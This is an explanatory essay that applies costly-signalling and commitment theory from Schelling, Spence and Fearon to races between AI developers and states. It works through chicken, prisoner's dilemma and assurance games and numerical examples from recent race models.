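# Costly signals and irreversible commitments in AI development races

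## What it means to commit to staying in an AI race

In an AI capability race, developers, or the states behind them, each try to build more capable systems before the others do. A developer's expectations about its rivals partly determine how fast it trains its systems, how much it spends on safety work and whether it continues at all, so each developer has some reason to influence what the others expect. Economists and international relations scholars have studied this kind of problem since the 1950s, mostly in the context of house sales, job applicants and nuclear war.

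Suppose developer A wants developer B to believe that A will keep training stronger models whatever B does. The easiest thing A can do is announce it. But B does not know whether A really would carry on, or would quit within the year if B kept pace because A is running out of money or its leaders fear what they are building. If the announcement would make B back off, a company that would quit has just as much reason to make it as one that would carry on. B can work this out, so it learns almost nothing from the announcement. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, makes the same point about leaders who threaten war. If a statement could make an opponent concede, resolved and unresolved leaders would all make it, and the opponent would have no reason to believe any of them.

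In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on deterrence, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that declaring something does not make it true, and that the other side may not believe it even when it is true. So A can try to prove something that is already true of itself, or it can change its situation so that quitting is no longer attractive. Much of the theory concerns the difference between these two approaches.

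B's belief matters because B's best choice may depend on what A does. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that advance a frontier carrying a shared risk of disaster. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. When firms cannot reliably tell whether their rivals have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each side tries to outlast the other. If a firm with those preferences became certain that its rival would never stop, it would have no reason to stop either, so A could convince B that it will stay in the race and still not get B to drop out.

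### Resolve, types and cheap talk

Resolve is how willing an actor is to keep going when a rival does not yield. A developer has high resolve if its owners would sell other assets to fund the next training run, and low resolve if its parent company would cut the budget after two bad quarters. The developer roughly knows its own resolve, but its rival has to guess. Game theorists call this kind of hidden characteristic the actor's type, and the rival assigns some probability to the developer being a high-resolve type and some to its being a low-resolve type.

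A would leave the race only if it permanently stopped developing more capable systems. If it stopped for a while and then resumed, it would only have paused. A could therefore halt training for a month to repair its security without weakening a commitment never to leave. But a rival who sees the halt on its first day may not be able to tell whether A has paused or left. A could remove that ambiguity by promising never to pause either, but then it couldn't pause to deal with an accident without breaking its promise.

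A little arithmetic shows what B can learn from something A does. Let *p* be the probability B gave to A being resolved beforehand, and *q* the chance that an unresolved developer would have done the same thing. If a resolved developer would certainly have done it, B's new estimate is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If B starts with even odds that a developer is resolved (*p* = ½), and then sees it take an action that a resolved developer would always take, B's new estimate depends on *q*, the probability that an unresolved developer would do the same. The easier the action is to imitate, the higher *q* is. If *q* = 1, the estimate stays at one half. If *q* = ½, it rises to two thirds, and if *q* = 0, B becomes certain that the developer is resolved.

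Cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker nothing, whether or not it is true. A chief executive's remark in an interview that the company will never slow down is cheap talk as long as nobody will hold him to it, and *q* for such a remark is close to 1. A costly signal is an act that an unresolved actor would find too expensive to imitate, such as a large non-refundable deposit on computing capacity that only a developer still training models in three years could use. Cheap talk can still convey information, and Slantchev notes that how much depends on how antagonistic the parties are. Two developers who both dread an accident have at least some interest in understanding each other.

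### Schelling and the burned bridge

Schelling's idea of commitment started outside military affairs. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that it came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. He then saw constant examples during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations under the Marshall Plan. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) stated the resulting paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...".

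His example is a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If the seller knows the true value, she has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that he will go no higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price, he would gain less than $4,000 from the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. He has made his claim true without deceiving anyone, and the seller can take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

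In the military version, from the 1966 chapter, an army has a bridge behind it. An enemy who expects the army to retreat will keep advancing while the bridge stands. Once the general burns it, the army can only fight, and the enemy must plan for that whatever the army would prefer. The enemy now decides whether the two sides clash, because it has what lawyers call the last clear chance to avoid it. Schelling adds that governments give up options partly to show their intentions and partly to acquire those intentions.

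A commitment is an act that changes an actor's later options or payoffs so that it will do what it said. Credibility is the extent to which others believe that it will. An AI developer can have either without the other. A secret contract that fines the company heavily for halting development commits it but convinces no rival, because rivals don't know about it. A founder famous for stubbornness may convince everyone without having bound himself to anything. The standard example of having both comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. One driver throws his steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay mainly about bargaining between future AI systems, also uses this example and mentions companies that tie themselves to a strategy by investing irreversibly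 in specific assets. It warns that an actor using such a device is still an intelligent agent and may have arranged a way out beforehand.

Schelling acknowledged that the tactic fails easily. The seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A developer's contract with a chip supplier or a cloud company has the same weakness if the supplier would settle for part of the money. The tactic can also fail when both sides bind themselves at once. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by post who each sign an irrevocable offer before the other's letter arrives. The offers are incompatible, so there is no sale. Two developers who each committed to racing before learning of the other's commitment would be in the same position, and neither could act on the information when it came.

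More recently, Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, has objected that states and leaders avoid tying their hands. He argues from the crises of the Cold War that they make flexible commitments instead, because the risk of being dragged into the wrong war is too great. This is a claim about how they behave, and it does not refute Schelling's logic. But it is a reason to check whether any commitment an AI developer appears to make can be reversed, especially if its leaders think the systems they are building could be dangerous. Companies routinely invest in plant that has no other use, however, so Reiter's evidence may apply less well to them than to governments.

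### Spence and the cost of imitation

Commitment works by changing what A will want later. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) is instead about how someone can reveal what is already true. An employer can see an applicant's education but not his productivity. In Spence's example, less able applicants are worth 1 to the employer and able ones 2, and a quantity *y* of education costs the less able *y* and the able only *y*/2, in money and effort together. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less able get no education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, which means *y*\* is above 1. The able get *y*\* of education if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, which means *y*\* is below 2. If *y*\* is between 1 and 2, only the able get the education, so the employer is right to treat it as a sign of productivity, even though education doesn't raise productivity in the example.

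The same inequalities apply to a developer buying chips (the figures here are invented). Suppose that convincing B it will stay in the race is worth $10 billion to A, because B would then yield. A developer that plans to quit loses the full price of the chips, while one that plans to stay recovers half of it by using them. If B takes a $15 billion order as proof, only the developer that plans to stay will buy, because its net cost is $7.5 billion, while the other would lose $15 billion to gain $10 billion. This is a separating outcome, in which different types act differently and so reveal which type they are. If an $8 billion order were enough to convince B, both types would buy. That would be a pooling outcome, in which the types act alike and B learns nothing from the order. If B required a $25 billion order, neither would buy.

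The amount a developer spends therefore proves little on its own. Spence shows that a signal must cost less for the better type, because otherwise everyone invests in it in the same way and nobody can tell the types apart. Whether spending on computing capacity meets that condition is an empirical question, and much depends on how much the capacity would sell for if its owner left the race. In the invented example, any threshold between $10 billion and $20 billion separates the types, but the resolved developer pays almost twice as much at the upper end as at the lower end to give B the same information.

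Spence called observable attributes signals if the sender can change them and indices if they are fixed. The country where a developer has its headquarters is close to an index, and so, in the short run, is a parent company with large profits from another business. B will consider these along with A's deliberate actions. A can also send a signal without having B in mind. Spence's applicant need not think of himself as signalling when he goes to college, and a developer that orders chips only to serve its customers may still change a rival's estimate of its resolve.

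### Informing, committing and preparing

Schelling's general ties his hands by burning bridges, while Spence's student sinks costs. According to Martin (2010) in *International Institutions*, scholars of international relations often confused the two until Fearon (1997) separated them in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. That distinction leaves out a third effect, which is that mobilising can improve an army's chance of winning. Slantchev starts there, since armies mobilise mainly to win.

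A developer that builds a very large data centre may inform others of its resolve, because a developer with low resolve would not have paid for it. It may also commit itself to staying in the race, because once the data centre is built, another training run costs less and quitting means abandoning a half-used asset. Building the data centre also prepares the developer to compete, since it can now train a stronger model than before and is better placed to win.

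An action can have one of these effects without the other. Money spent on a lavish publicity campaign might inform a rival, but the developer cannot recover it by staying or quitting, so a sensible company will ignore it when deciding whether to quit. Slantchev makes the same point about sunk costs in a crisis: they cannot affect the decision to attack at the last moment for avoiding war, so their function is purely informational. A secret improvement in training methods, by contrast, prepares the developer without informing anybody. Slantchev finds it hard to think of pure sunk costs in military affairs, because almost anything that improves an army also changes how attractive fighting is. Exercises held far from the likely war zone are a possible exception. AI developers seem to be in much the same situation, because most of the things they could conspicuously spend money on are also needed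 for the next model.

If A's data centre only reveals A's resolve, B can update its beliefs and is otherwise no worse off. If it also makes A better able to compete, B has lost ground whatever it believes about A's resolve, and may have to respond even if it thinks A is bluffing. In Slantchev's model, the combination of these effects can lead to war even after both sides have learned each other's resolve. Under uncertainty, each mobilises enough to make itself willing to fight but too little to make the other give in. An AI race has no exact counterpart to the attack, but two developers could plausibly reach a similar point, where each has built too much capacity to walk away and neither is far enough ahead to make the other quit.

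### Who sends the signals and who reads them

So far A has been a single actor. In practice the senders are companies, their leaders, and governments, whose goals sometimes differ. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), pointed out that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI and that their incentives may diverge from those of the state where they are headquartered. A company can race while its government would prefer restraint, or the other way round. A chief executive who stakes his reputation on a commitment can lose his job, and his successor need not feel bound by it.

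Divided authority can also strengthen a commitment. Schelling describes union officials who stir up their members before a wage negotiation until the officials can no longer accept less than $2 an hour. He also describes a government whose negotiators are bound by a law that the legislature will not meet in time to change. The leader of an AI company who has told staff and investors for years that slowing down would be a betrayal has reduced his own power to slow down in the same way. A ministry whose funding parliament has already approved for the next five years is in a similar position.

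Rival companies, rival states, investors and the developer's own staff all interpret a developer's signals that it will stay in the race. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on signals of good intentions, considers how easily someone could fake a signal, how its meaning depends on context and perspective, and how that meaning shifts over time under perverse incentives. These questions apply equally to signals of resolve. If a company places a very large order of chips, a rival company may take it as evidence that the buyer will not quit. A rival state, unable to tell how far the company acts for its government, may take the order as part of a national programme and respond with its own. Investors may see confidence in future demand, or recklessness, and some staff may conclude that those urging caution have lost the argument inside the company. CSET accepts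 that signals can be noisy and sometimes confuse part of their audience, and that sending them involves tensions between transparency, privacy and security.

A developer cannot easily tell these audiences different things, because they read the same news. If it reassures its shareholders that it could cancel most of its spending within a year, its rivals learn that it could still leave the race. CSET describes a credible pledge as one that the developer would suffer for breaking, whether politically, reputationally or financially. Some of these audiences could inflict that harm, for example investors by selling their shares or engineers by resigning. Whether they would punish a developer for leaving the race or for refusing to leave depends on what they wanted from the developer.

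## When a commitment to keep racing changes what a rival does

Suppose A has publicly made an irreversible commitment to keep training stronger models, and B no longer doubts that A will follow through. B's next move depends on how it ranks the remaining outcomes, and people who describe AI development as a race disagree about that ranking.

Three small games cover most of the disagreement. In each, A and B choose once between racing and stopping, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. The payoffs are illustrative, and each cell lists A's first.

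### Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In chicken, the worst outcome for either developer is that both race.

| Chicken | B races | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A races | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| A stops | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If B expects A to race, it gets 0 by racing and 1 by stopping, so it stops. If it expects A to stop, it gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping, so it races. The game has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither player would gain by changing only its own choice. Either A races and B stops, or B races and A stops. The payoffs in the table don't favour either outcome, and if each developer picks at random, racing half the time, both average 2. A can bring about the first outcome by committing itself to race where B can see it. B then stops, so A gets 4 and B gets 1.

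But B could have done the same. If each commits before learning of the other's commitment, like the crossed letters in Schelling's example, both get 0, less than either would have had by giving way. So each has a reason to commit early and publicly, and a developer that learns in time of its rival's commitment should drop its own.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst outcome is to stop while the other races.

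| Prisoner's dilemma | B races | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A races | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| A stops | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

B now does better by racing whatever A does, because it gets 1 instead of 0 if A races and 4 instead of 3 if A stops. It would have raced anyway, so A's commitment doesn't change B's choice, and A has wasted whatever it spent on committing. A may also have lost the chance to make a deal. If the two could sign an enforceable contract, each could offer to stop on condition that the other did, and both would get 3 instead of 1, but A can't make that offer if it can no longer stop.

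The assurance game differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that the best outcome is for both to stop.

| Assurance game | B races | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A races | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| A stops | 0, 3 | 4, 4 |

It is also known as a stag hunt, after a parable by Rousseau that a commentary in Fortune (2026) applies to AI competition between countries. In the parable, hunters must work together to catch a stag, but each can catch a rabbit alone. B wants to do whatever A does. If B thinks A will stop with probability *r*, B's expected payoff is 4*r* from stopping and 3*r* + (1 − *r*) from racing, so B stops only if *r* is above one half.

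Two developers who trust each other enough to stop get 4 each. If A then credibly commits to racing, B races too, and each developer's payoff falls from 4 to 1. In this game A should want to commit to stopping, because B would then stop as well and both would get 4. In chicken, the same commitment would give A 1 and B 4, and in the prisoner's dilemma it would give A 0.

### How sure the rival has to be

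B will rarely be certain that A has bound itself. Return to chicken, and let *q* now be the probability, in B's eyes, that A is committed to racing. If A is not committed, it stops. B gets 4(1 − *q*) by racing, because it wins 4 against an uncommitted A and nothing against a committed one. By stopping it gets *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*. B therefore yields when

3 − 2*q* > 4 − 4*q*, which means *q* > ½.

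Raising *q* helps A only if *q* ends up above one half. A may spend a great deal of money raising it from 10% to 45%, and B will still race, so the two will collide if A really is committed. Raising it from 45% to 55% makes B stop. If B initially thinks there is a one-in-four chance that A is committed, A's signal has to be something that an uncommitted developer would do less than a third of the time. This holds whether A sends the signal by spending money or by giving up its option to back out.

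The threshold of one half depends on the numbers in the table. B gives up 1 if it stops when A would have stopped too (3 instead of 4), and it gives up 1 if it races into a committed A (0 instead of 1). If a collision were worth −9 to each side instead of 0, B would give up 10 by racing into a committed A, so it would yield whenever *q* was above 1/11. The worse the collision would be for B, the less sure B has to be of A's commitment before it yields. This only works if B can avoid the collision by stopping. An AI catastrophe might happen even with a single developer racing, and then stopping would not protect B.

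### When one racer is enough to cause the catastrophe

Formal work on AI races starts with *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). In their model, competing teams decide how much safety to give up for speed, and they give up more when they are more hostile to one another or know more about one another's progress. The model doesn't cover why teams invest in the race. Later models do, and each requires assumptions about who suffers in a catastrophe and how bad it is to come second.

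*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries choosing between a baseline and an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economically or militarily relevant tasks. The country that reaches AGI first wins a first prize, and the other wins a smaller second prize, which includes what it gains by adopting the technology later. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm *c* once AGI arrives, which represents loss of control, misuse or war between great powers.

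By accelerating against a baseline rival, a country raises its expected prize by

(½ − *x*)(first prize − second prize).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than *c*, and a coordination game like the one in the assurance table if it is smaller. Suppose the first prize is 10, the second prize is 2 and *x* = ¼, so that the gain is 2. With *c* = 1, each country gets 6 if both stay on the baseline and 5 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 7 and its rival gets 3. Each therefore accelerates. With *c* = 3, a country that accelerates alone gets 5, which is less than the 6 it gets if both stay on the baseline, so mutual restraint is stable.

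The game never becomes chicken, however large *c* is. Once A accelerates, B will incur *c* whatever it does, so B can then influence only its chance of the first prize. Abraham and colleagues observe that in every game they analyse, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. A's commitment to race would therefore either make no difference or end cooperation that could have lasted.

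Unlike an unconditional commitment to race, a conditional threat to accelerate can sustain cooperation in a version of the RAND model with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any one of them. Both countries develop AI steadily until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. The threat can work if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and steady development is better for both countries in the meantime than joint acceleration. Each country must also be able to detect that its rival has accelerated and must remain able to hold back itself, which an unconditional commitment to race rules out.

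B may also have options other than racing and stopping. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the United States and China. It finds that mutual cooperation would bring the highest growth, but that in the dominant equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, reaches a similar division with fewer quantities. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that wins with an AI it controls gets *W*, and the loser gets −*W*. With probability *p* the winner loses control of its AI, and then both sides lose *D*. If the other side pauses, building pays (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is below 0 when

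*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

Above that probability of doom, the race is a stag hunt. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence cannot work unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". That is right under the formula only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

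How bad it is to lose to a rival doesn't affect this crossover point, because nobody loses to a rival when both pause. It does matter once the rival builds. A side that still pauses then risks both doom and defeat, so for any *p* below 1 it prefers to build as well. One commenter on the essay thought *W* might be much larger than the essay assumes, since a leader might believe superintelligence would let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. A larger *W* would raise both the crossover point and the range of *p* in which the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

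Katzke and Futerman (2025) also describe the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that two assumptions that might lead the United States to race also make the race extremely dangerous: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player. If both papers are right, a developer that proves it will never stop is harming itself.

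*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the risk of catastrophe depend on which state wins. Two states either pause or race towards superintelligence. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while a state that pauses and still wins has none. The 15% estimate is based on surveys of AI researchers, and the preprint treats it as very uncertain. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is now the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1. Loss of control harms both states by *C*. A pausing state might still win, so its pause makes a safe outcome somewhat more likely even if its rival races. In the RAND model, by contrast, one country's restraint does not reduce the shared harm.

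Each state then has two thresholds for *C*. Above the lower one, it pauses if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it pauses even if its rival races. If the states are equally capable, *W* is 1, and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels the preprint plots, the formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of a safe win. If *W* is 0.7, which makes coming second less bad, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

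In the case with *W* = 1, A's commitment would achieve little at any value of *C*. When *C* is below 1.6, B races anyway. Between 1.6 and 8.9, B would have paused if A did, but the commitment makes it race. Above 8.9, B would have paused without the commitment, and A is now bound to race alone, which it likes less than a mutual pause.

When the states are unequal, one may pause while the other races, which resembles the game of chicken. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both followed the same policy. For values of *C* between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and fears an accident, and it would do so whether or not the laggard had committed to racing.

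They also argue that governments increasingly see *C* as high, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of national AI safety institutes since 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't show how governments weigh a loss of control against geopolitical supremacy. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language summary from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, accepts that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect the benefits of racing to outweigh the dangers.

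### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter anyone

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) concludes that frightening both sides would not be enough to slow them down, even if the shared catastrophe is large enough to turn the race into an assurance game. In his model, the first player to deploy AGI pays a cost *I*. With probability *π*, the system is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend. It is then worth *V* in total, and the follower receives a share *S* of that value. Otherwise, both players suffer a catastrophic loss of size *D*.

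Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. The player will deploy once *V* is above *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is. With *S* = 0, *π* = ½, *I* = 1 and *D* = 10, that threshold is 2. At *V* = 6 the leader expects 3 − 5 − 1 = −3 and the follower expects −5, so a player will deploy at an expected loss of 3 to avoid an expected loss of 5. Compared with a payoff of zero, deployment would not be worthwhile until *V* reached 12. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds, here from 2 to 12, the suicide region. It widens as *D* grows.

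The two models compare different things, so this result need not contradict RAND's. In the RAND model, a country decides whether to accelerate when its rival might not. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, on the grounds that the race is already under way, so a player that waits will see its rival deploy. Tan's comparison leaves out the outcome in which neither player ever deploys. If that outcome gives both players 0, then at *V* = 6 each would prefer it to leading at −3, and would prefer leading to following at −5, as in the assurance game. A credible commitment by A never to stop would rule out that outcome and put B in the position Tan describes.

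This result depends on the value of second place, *S*, which Tan puts near zero because he expects the first AGI to give its owner dominance in every domain. If the follower were guaranteed half the value, the leader would have no advantage to race for, and the deployment threshold would rise without limit. A treaty to share the proceeds might therefore slow the race when a warning about the size of the disaster would not.

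Tan also considers players who think themselves safer than their rivals. For them, leading is worth an extra *D* multiplied by the difference between the two alignment probabilities. In the example, if a player gives its own system a 50% chance of being aligned and its rival's 40%, it gains an extra 1 by leading. This cancels the deployment cost, so the player will deploy at any positive *V*. A larger *D* matters here because it makes the player more eager to lead. If B instead trusted A's system more than its own, say 80% against 50%, it would let A go first unless *V* was above 8. So if a developer with a good reputation for safety announced that it would never leave the race, it might provoke its rival less than another developer would.

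### When a rival's exit lowers the risk

A's commitment to keep racing can make B yield only if B is better off stopping than racing while A continues. This is possible if it is more dangerous for both to race than for one to race alone. Abraham and colleagues mention that this assumption would alter their game. In the RAND example with *c* = 1, suppose the shared cost is 4 when both countries accelerate. Each then gets 2 if both accelerate, but would get 3 by staying on the baseline while the other accelerates. The game is now chicken, so a commitment by A would make B yield.

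A commitment to keep building can make a rival pause only if a second builder adds enough danger. In the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the probability of doom is *p* if one side builds and *p*₂ if both do. Let *W* be how good winning is and *D* how bad doom is. B prefers to build against a pausing A if (1 − *p*)*W* is larger than *pD*, and to pause against a building A if (*p*₂ − *p*)*D* is larger than (1 − *p*)*W*. Both can hold only if *p*₂ is more than twice *p*. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and one builder creates a 5% risk, the risk from two would have to be about 16% before B would pause.

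Rivalry could plausibly double the risk of misalignment if it cuts into the time for safety research. In Tan's model, this risk falls exponentially with research time, so losing a certain number of months always doubles it. That number depends on how fast the risk falls, which Tan has to assume. But B gains nothing by stopping unless A uses the extra time for safety research.

Money could also produce a game of chicken, especially between companies. If the market will support only one very expensive frontier model, two companies that both pay for the next generation may both lose money, while one that drops out can still sell products built on its competitor's model. Coming second would then be disappointing but tolerable. It would be much worse for a state that expects the winner to dominate it militarily, so a commitment to keep racing might persuade a rival company to withdraw but prompt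 that company's government to step in.

The essay *Pause from Behind* considers a race in which the laggard stops first. It assumes that whoever finishes first either gains complete control over the world or loses control of a superintelligence that kills everyone, and that a longer pause by the leader beforehand makes the second outcome less likely. A laggard that cannot win whatever it does may as well lose with a lower risk of extinction, so it should stop and prove to the leader that it has. The leader, now safe from being overtaken, then has a reason to pause too, until the risk has come down or the laggard starts again.

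This works only if the laggard prefers defeat to extinction and has little hope of a useful second-place system, and if the leader is confident that the laggard has really stopped and could not catch up in secret. In May 2026, the essay's author added that they mostly no longer agreed with the argument, because progress might not be smooth enough for it and a short pause might do little to solve alignment.

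Tan predicts instead that a laggard may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence when it learns its rival is about to finish, because it expects to lose everything otherwise. Both predictions could be right about different laggards. A laggard that is two years behind and expects the leader's victory to be tolerable has little to gain from sprinting, but one that is two months behind and expects subjugation may try it.

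A leader that wants the laggard to stop should therefore make its lead look impossible to overcome, while keeping the ability to slow down. It can still do this after committing never to leave the race, provided it hasn't also promised never to pause. With that second promise in place, the laggard's exit would not improve safety, so the laggard might as well keep racing on the small chance that the leader stumbles.

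## Burned money and burned bridges: two ways to show resolve

A leader that wants a laggard to give up must convince it that the leader would stay in the race if challenged. The leader can do this by spending money it can't recover, or by arranging a penalty for itself if it later quits. Fearon compared these options in 1997 using two games between states, which translate fairly easily to AI developers.

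### Who moves, and when each cost falls due

Suppose developer A holds the leading position in the market for frontier models, and developer B is considering a large programme of its own to take that position. The moves come in this order:

1. A learns how much the position is worth to it, and B learns how much it would be worth to B. Neither sees the other's figure, though each knows how likely the possible figures are.
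2. A chooses how large a signal to send, if any.
3. B sees the signal and decides whether to challenge A.
4. If B challenges, A either races on or leaves the race. If A leaves, B takes the position without a contest. If A races on, both pay for the contest and one of them wins.

The two games differ in when A takes a loss. If A burns money, it loses the money at step 2, before B decides whether to challenge, and can't get it back either way. If A burns a bridge, it sets up a penalty at step 2 that it suffers only at step 4, if B challenges and A then leaves. In Fearon's version, this penalty is an audience cost, which voters, investors, staff or allies impose on someone who breaks a public commitment.

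Fearon found that in equilibrium leaders never bluff with either signal, meaning that they never send one and then back down. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. A numerical example shows where the last two results come from. It uses the simplified game in *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026), where A is one of only two types.

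### Burned money in a worked example

In this invented example, the position is worth 10 to a resolved developer and 3 to an unresolved one. Racing on against a challenger succeeds half the time and costs 2 either way. A resolved developer therefore expects 5 − 2 = 3 from racing on, more than the 0 it gets by leaving. An unresolved developer expects 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so it would leave.

One rival in five wants the position so badly that it will challenge even a developer that is certain to keep racing. The other four will not challenge that developer, but will challenge one that is certain to leave.

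Now suppose B treats spending of *m* as proof of resolve. An unresolved developer that spends *m* keeps its position against four rivals in five and leaves when it meets the fifth, so it expects

0.8 × 3 − *m* = 2.4 − *m*.

If an unresolved developer spends nothing, every rival challenges it and it gets 0. It will therefore not imitate a resolved developer if *m* is above 2.4.

A resolved developer that spends *m* also keeps its position against four rivals in five, but it races on against the fifth. It expects

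0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 − *m* = 8.6 − *m*.

If the resolved developer spends nothing, B takes it for an unresolved one. Every rival then challenges it, and its expected payoff is only 3. Spending is worthwhile for the resolved developer as long as *m* is below 5.6, so burned money separates the types if *m* is between 2.4 and 5.6.

As in Spence's example, the upper end of that range is wasteful. Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, explains how Fearon narrows it down. Suppose B demanded 4 as proof. A resolved developer could spend 2.5 instead. An unresolved developer would lose by spending 2.5 even if B believed it completely, so B ought to conclude that whoever spent 2.5 is resolved. The same reasoning works against any threshold above 2.4, and in the end the resolved developer spends 2.4 and no more. (Game theorists call the rule behind this reasoning the Intuitive Criterion.)

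Spending less than 2.4 doesn't work either. An unresolved developer would spend 1 if that convinced B it was resolved, so B shouldn't take that as proof of resolve. This is why Fearon describes signalling with sunk costs as "all or nothing". Senders in his model can have any valuation, yet only one size of signal appears. B doesn't need to know exactly how much A values the position, only whether A values it enough to race on. Slantchev adds that if even the most resolved sender doesn't value the prize very highly, the argument fails and some bluffing remains.

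### A penalty that creates resolve

Suppose that instead of burning money, A arranges a penalty for leaving the race. If B challenges, an unresolved A compares the penalty with the 0.5 it expects to lose by racing on. It leaves if the penalty is below 0.5. If the penalty is above 0.5, it races on, although it would much rather B had stayed away.

It might seem that an unresolved developer would avoid a penalty that could force it into a losing contest. But the penalty also keeps four rivals in five away. With a penalty above 0.5, the unresolved developer expects

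0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 2.3,

and without one it gets 0. So both types accept the penalty, and both race on if B challenges.

This penalty creates resolve in a developer that had none, whereas burned money reveals resolve that already existed. B learns nothing about A's type from the penalty, because resolved and unresolved developers do the same thing. But B no longer needs to know A's type, since either type would keep racing.

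Suppose half of all developers are resolved. With burned money, a resolved developer gets 8.6 − 2.4 = 6.2 and an unresolved one gets 0, for an average of 3.1. With the penalty, they get 8.6 and 2.3, for an average of 5.45. The resolved developer doesn't burn the 2.4, and it never incurs the penalty because it never leaves. The unresolved developer keeps a position it would otherwise have lost to any challenger.

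The extra risk of war has the same cause. With burned money, a contest happens only when a resolved developer meets a rival that nothing can deter, which is ½ × 0.2, or 10% of the time. With the penalty, unresolved developers also race on against those rivals, even though they don't think the prize is worth the fight, and the figure rises to 20%.

A counts only its own gains and losses when it chooses between the two. Using the penalty gains A 2.35 on average and raises the chance of a contest by ten percentage points. If each contest also harmed outsiders, perhaps by making an AI accident more likely, the expected extra harm would exceed A's gain once the harm per contest was above 23.5.

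A defender can go further and make leaving impossible. When Hernán Cortés heard that some of his men were talking of returning to Cuba, he had nine of his twelve ships run aground and stripped, so the expedition had little choice but to go on into Mexico. Slantchev finds that when defenders can do this, resolved ones always do, and so do some unresolved ones. In a related game, the defender can choose the probability that war follows automatically if the challenger resists its threat. A defender that makes the threat sets this probability at 100%, because a lower one would show that it wanted to keep a way out.

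Slantchev doubts that leaders do this often. He cites a study by Snyder and Diesing, who expected to find many such cases in their data on international crises but found no unambiguous ones. He also passes on advice from the Greek commander Xenophon, who wanted his own troops to see no safety except in victory but left the enemy an easy line of retreat. For a developer, this might mean burning its own bridges while keeping its models cheap for rivals to license, so that a rival that gives up still has a business.

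### What a separating penalty would require

A penalty can also reveal resolve, as burned money does, but only under strict conditions. The penalty must make an unresolved developer prefer to send no signal at all.

Consider an unresolved developer that has accepted a penalty. When B challenges, it takes whichever loss is smaller, the penalty or the loss from racing on. In the example, it meets such a challenge one time in five and gains 3 the other four times. Accepting the penalty is therefore a bad deal only if the smaller of the two losses is above 12, because

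0.8 × 3 = 0.2 × 12.

Even if A sets the penalty at 100, the unresolved developer will accept it and race on when B challenges, because it loses only 0.5 by racing on. With these numbers, no penalty can separate the types.

A larger share of undeterrable rivals would change this. If nine rivals in ten would challenge regardless, the signal would protect an unresolved developer only one time in ten. The smaller loss would then have to exceed only 3 × 0.1/0.9, or one third. The loss from racing on is larger than that, so any penalty above one third would separate the types. With the other figures unchanged, separation becomes possible when more than six rivals in seven are undeterrable, but the signal then achieves very little because most rivals ignore it.

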